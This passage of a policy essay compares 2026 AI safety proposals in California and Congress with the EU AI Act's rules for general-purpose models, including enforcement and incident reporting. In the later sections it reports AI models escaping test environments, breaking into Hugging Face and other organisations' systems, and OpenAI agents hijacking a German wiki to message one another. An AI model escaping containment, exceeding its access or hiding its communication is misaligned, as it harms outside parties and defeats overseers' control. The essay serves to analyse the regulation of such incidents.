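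California may now supply such standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of it, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that under the resulting recommendations, released in November, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards. Developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopted this plan and paid for enough expert staff, California would meet all three demands. The plan is still only a set of recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work on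 it with the legislature from January.

In Congress, three proposals would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves out the core of what Newman and her co-authors want.
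- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent testers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside companies. They would test models before release and before the company used them internally.

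The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining what the op-ed and the policy brief propose, since it includes standards, a duty to meet them, testing before release and a regulator that can refuse approval. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Newman does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the three.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, unlike the June 2026 draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A legal duty is harder to abandon than a promise, but the companies it binds may still help to write it. Companies are trying to influence what Congress passes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues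 that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The White House has acted without a new statute. In October 2026 President Trump was calling on the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). By early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Those auditors may do useful work, but a policy that rests on the White House alone can change whenever the president changes his mind. This problem is similar to the op-ed's complaint about promises that depend on a company's executives.

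## Her view of the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has gone further than Congress, and since August 2026 it has had both a law on general-purpose models and an office with the power to enforce it. Newman's two main comments on that law, in the 2021 interview with Venkina and the 2023 op-ed, were about drafts, so they show more about what she wanted from the law than about what she thinks of the final version.

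### The 2021 interview

When Venkina interviewed Newman, the AI Act was a proposal that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published seven months earlier. It sorted AI by use, with bans on a few uses, duties for "high-risk" ones and voluntary guidelines for the rest. GZERO Media gives decisions about hiring and access to education as examples of the high-risk uses the Commission had in mind. The draft would have imposed duties on a company selling software to rank job applicants, but none on a company for training a general-purpose language model, because it had no chapter on such models.

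Venkina quotes Newman as calling the proposal "not an extreme regulatory proposal" because it left most uses of AI unregulated. Newman had already written that talk of a regulatory "gulf" between the EU and the United States was "excessive and counterproductive". When Venkina asked why, Newman answered that many American cities had banned the police from using real-time biometric surveillance, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had indicated that this law covers AI products. She conceded that the EU had stricter privacy laws.

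She also hoped the US and the EU would write standards together. They had just launched the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for their officials, which she called "a really powerful opportunity". She expected NIST's framework, then unfinished, to give companies a common language, and said the EU was watching that work.

She defended the draft against the charge that it was extreme, but that does not mean she thought it was strong enough, since she also worried in the interview about holding developers accountable.

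### How foundation models entered the Act

Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, added language on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in 2022, according to *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023). The Council settled its position that December, a week after ChatGPT launched, and the European Parliament later added provisions on foundation models, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2023). The Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text.

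In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and several other groups published a brief against exempting the developers of these models. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. Newman is not among the authors the AI Now Institute names, so the brief is not evidence of her views, but its main argument is close to the op-ed's. It argues that companies that build on a model cannot effectively fix problems that arose in its development, and that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The brief is warier of testing than the op-ed, which asks for standard evaluation procedures. It warns that a law endorsing narrow evaluation methods could lead to a "superficial checkbox exercise".

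By late 2023 the negotiators were deadlocked over foundation models. Parliament wanted requirements for these models, while the Commission and Spain, which was chairing the Council, each proposed two tiers of rules. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023).

The three governments had a serious case for their position. In a statement that Willison (2023) quotes, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and the law bans the malware but not the language. Mistral also complained about the burden of compliance, which would probably be heavier for a young European company than for Google. A government that wanted such companies to grow had reason to worry about that. The governments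 could also point out that the Commission had originally designed the Act to regulate uses of AI.

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) replied that leaving these models without binding rules would be "a gross mistake". Mensch's analogy is also weak in a way that matters for Newman's argument, because a C programmer has to work out how to write the malware, while a model can write much of it for someone who couldn't. The developer can change the model's behavior for every user at once.

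Newman, Barrett and their co-authors published their op-ed on 5 December 2023, in the last week of the talks. They called the attempt to weaken or remove the rules for foundation models a "particularly concerning shift", because these models carried serious risks. They did not name the governments behind the attempt or answer those governments' arguments about uses and costs.

The negotiators reached a deal three days later, after a 36-hour session. Fox (2023) reported in *Base model regulation in the AI Act* that developers of models such as GPT-4 would face binding rules instead of a voluntary commitment. The op-ed had argued for this outcome, though there is no sign that it influenced the deal.

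### What the Act requires of developers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls providers, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires all providers to document their models, give information to the authorities and to downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the Copilot example, OpenAI would have to give GitHub information about GPT-4 that GitHub could not obtain by itself. A downstream company that doesn't get the required information can now complain through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

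Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of such risks includes help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Berkeley Profile lists similar severe harms.

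The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's failed SB 1047, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to such thresholds also applies to the EU's. The Act partly addresses the objection by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

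A voluntary Code of Practice explains the Act's rules in more detail. Developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this another way. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassessing risks after a serious incident and to adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. A developer that breaks the Act's rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

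### The Act and the three demands

Newman made both comments before the Act's text was final, so comparing the Act with the op-ed's three demands applies her criteria but does not establish her view of the final text.

The Code sets out many procedures for evaluating models, but each signatory still decides its own criteria for unacceptable risk. The op-ed called for the standards to include these criteria. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made a related complaint. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the letter said that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

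The Act largely meets this demand for a legal duty. A company that declines to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. Part of the French, German and Italian proposal survives, since companies write much of their own risk policy, but the Commission can order them to do more.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

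The European Commission's power of access is particularly strong. Under the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can get access to a model's source code and weights, and can make a developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. With this access, it could check practices that Newman's team could not check in 2023, when it rated models from public information. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

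So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two incidents had drawn its attention. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

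In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December or slip into January. The Commission has not yet fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules. However, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September.

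Resources are the weaker half of this demand. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The non-profit Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Sixty outside scientists advise the AI Office, but they can't replace staff who work on a case every day.

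### Reporting serious incidents

The duty to report serious incidents shows how much depends on the wording of a rule. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
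- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The Commission published draft guidance in 2025, but it concerns Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case because it killed nobody, and whether it seriously harmed property depends on whether a company's data and servers count as property and how much damage is serious. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. This is a real danger, because a model can escape from a test and do little damage. The regulator would still want to know about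 the escape, since the next one could be worse.

There is also a dispute over whether the Act applied to these models. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

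The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model can get out of control before anyone sells it. It is also closer to the pre-release evaluations recommended in Newman's 2023 policy brief. But a company facing a large fine would probably argue for the narrower reading, and a clear text would strengthen the EU's position.

OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. According to Foo (2026), EU officials said in July that both companies had informed them of their incidents before the news became public. But Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Soares adds that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

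In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message one another. OpenAI did file a report on this, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without a date, outsiders can't judge whether the company met the deadline.

The Berkeley group's minimum practices are broader. They include reporting "circumstances that could result in impacts or harms", which would cover an escape that caused no damage. The Code also covers near misses, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report includes data on them only if they may be connected to a serious incident. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would be easier to apply than one that depends on how bad the damage was.

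### The EU-US divide since 2021

Newman's claim that people exaggerated the divide between the EU and the United States was already open to dispute when she made it. The Centre for European Reform (2021), a think tank, had written in July that tension between the two approaches was "increasingly obvious", because the EU wanted an overarching law and the United States preferred voluntary standards. But a February 2022 article from Brookings, an American think tank, found that new regulatory activity under President Biden was bringing the United States closer to the EU. Newman's view was reasonable for the uses of AI that the two sides were then discussing.

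The cooperation she hoped for produced some results. The Trade and Technology Council's working group on AI published a shared terminology, according to the German Marshall Fund (2024). The terminology is useful groundwork, but it falls well short of common standards that developers in both the US and the EU must meet.

By February 2025 CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, was describing the United States as "sprinting in the opposite direction" from the EU on technology rules. The Commission can order a frontier developer to provide access to its model or take it off the market, while Congress has passed no comparable law and NIST still promotes voluntary standards. California, New York and Illinois have narrowed the gap with their own laws, so the contrast is sharpest between the EU and the US federal government.

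For uses of AI, the gap is smaller in practice than the Act suggests, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Much of what Newman called moderate in 2021 is therefore not yet in effect. The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 draft, are already in effect.

The divide could narrow again. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opportunity, though it would take time.

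Newman also said in 2021 that regional laws can shape how companies act around the world, and gave EU privacy law as an example. This remark has held up better. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki, but that the AI Act might. OpenAI has thus had to explain the events to the EU.
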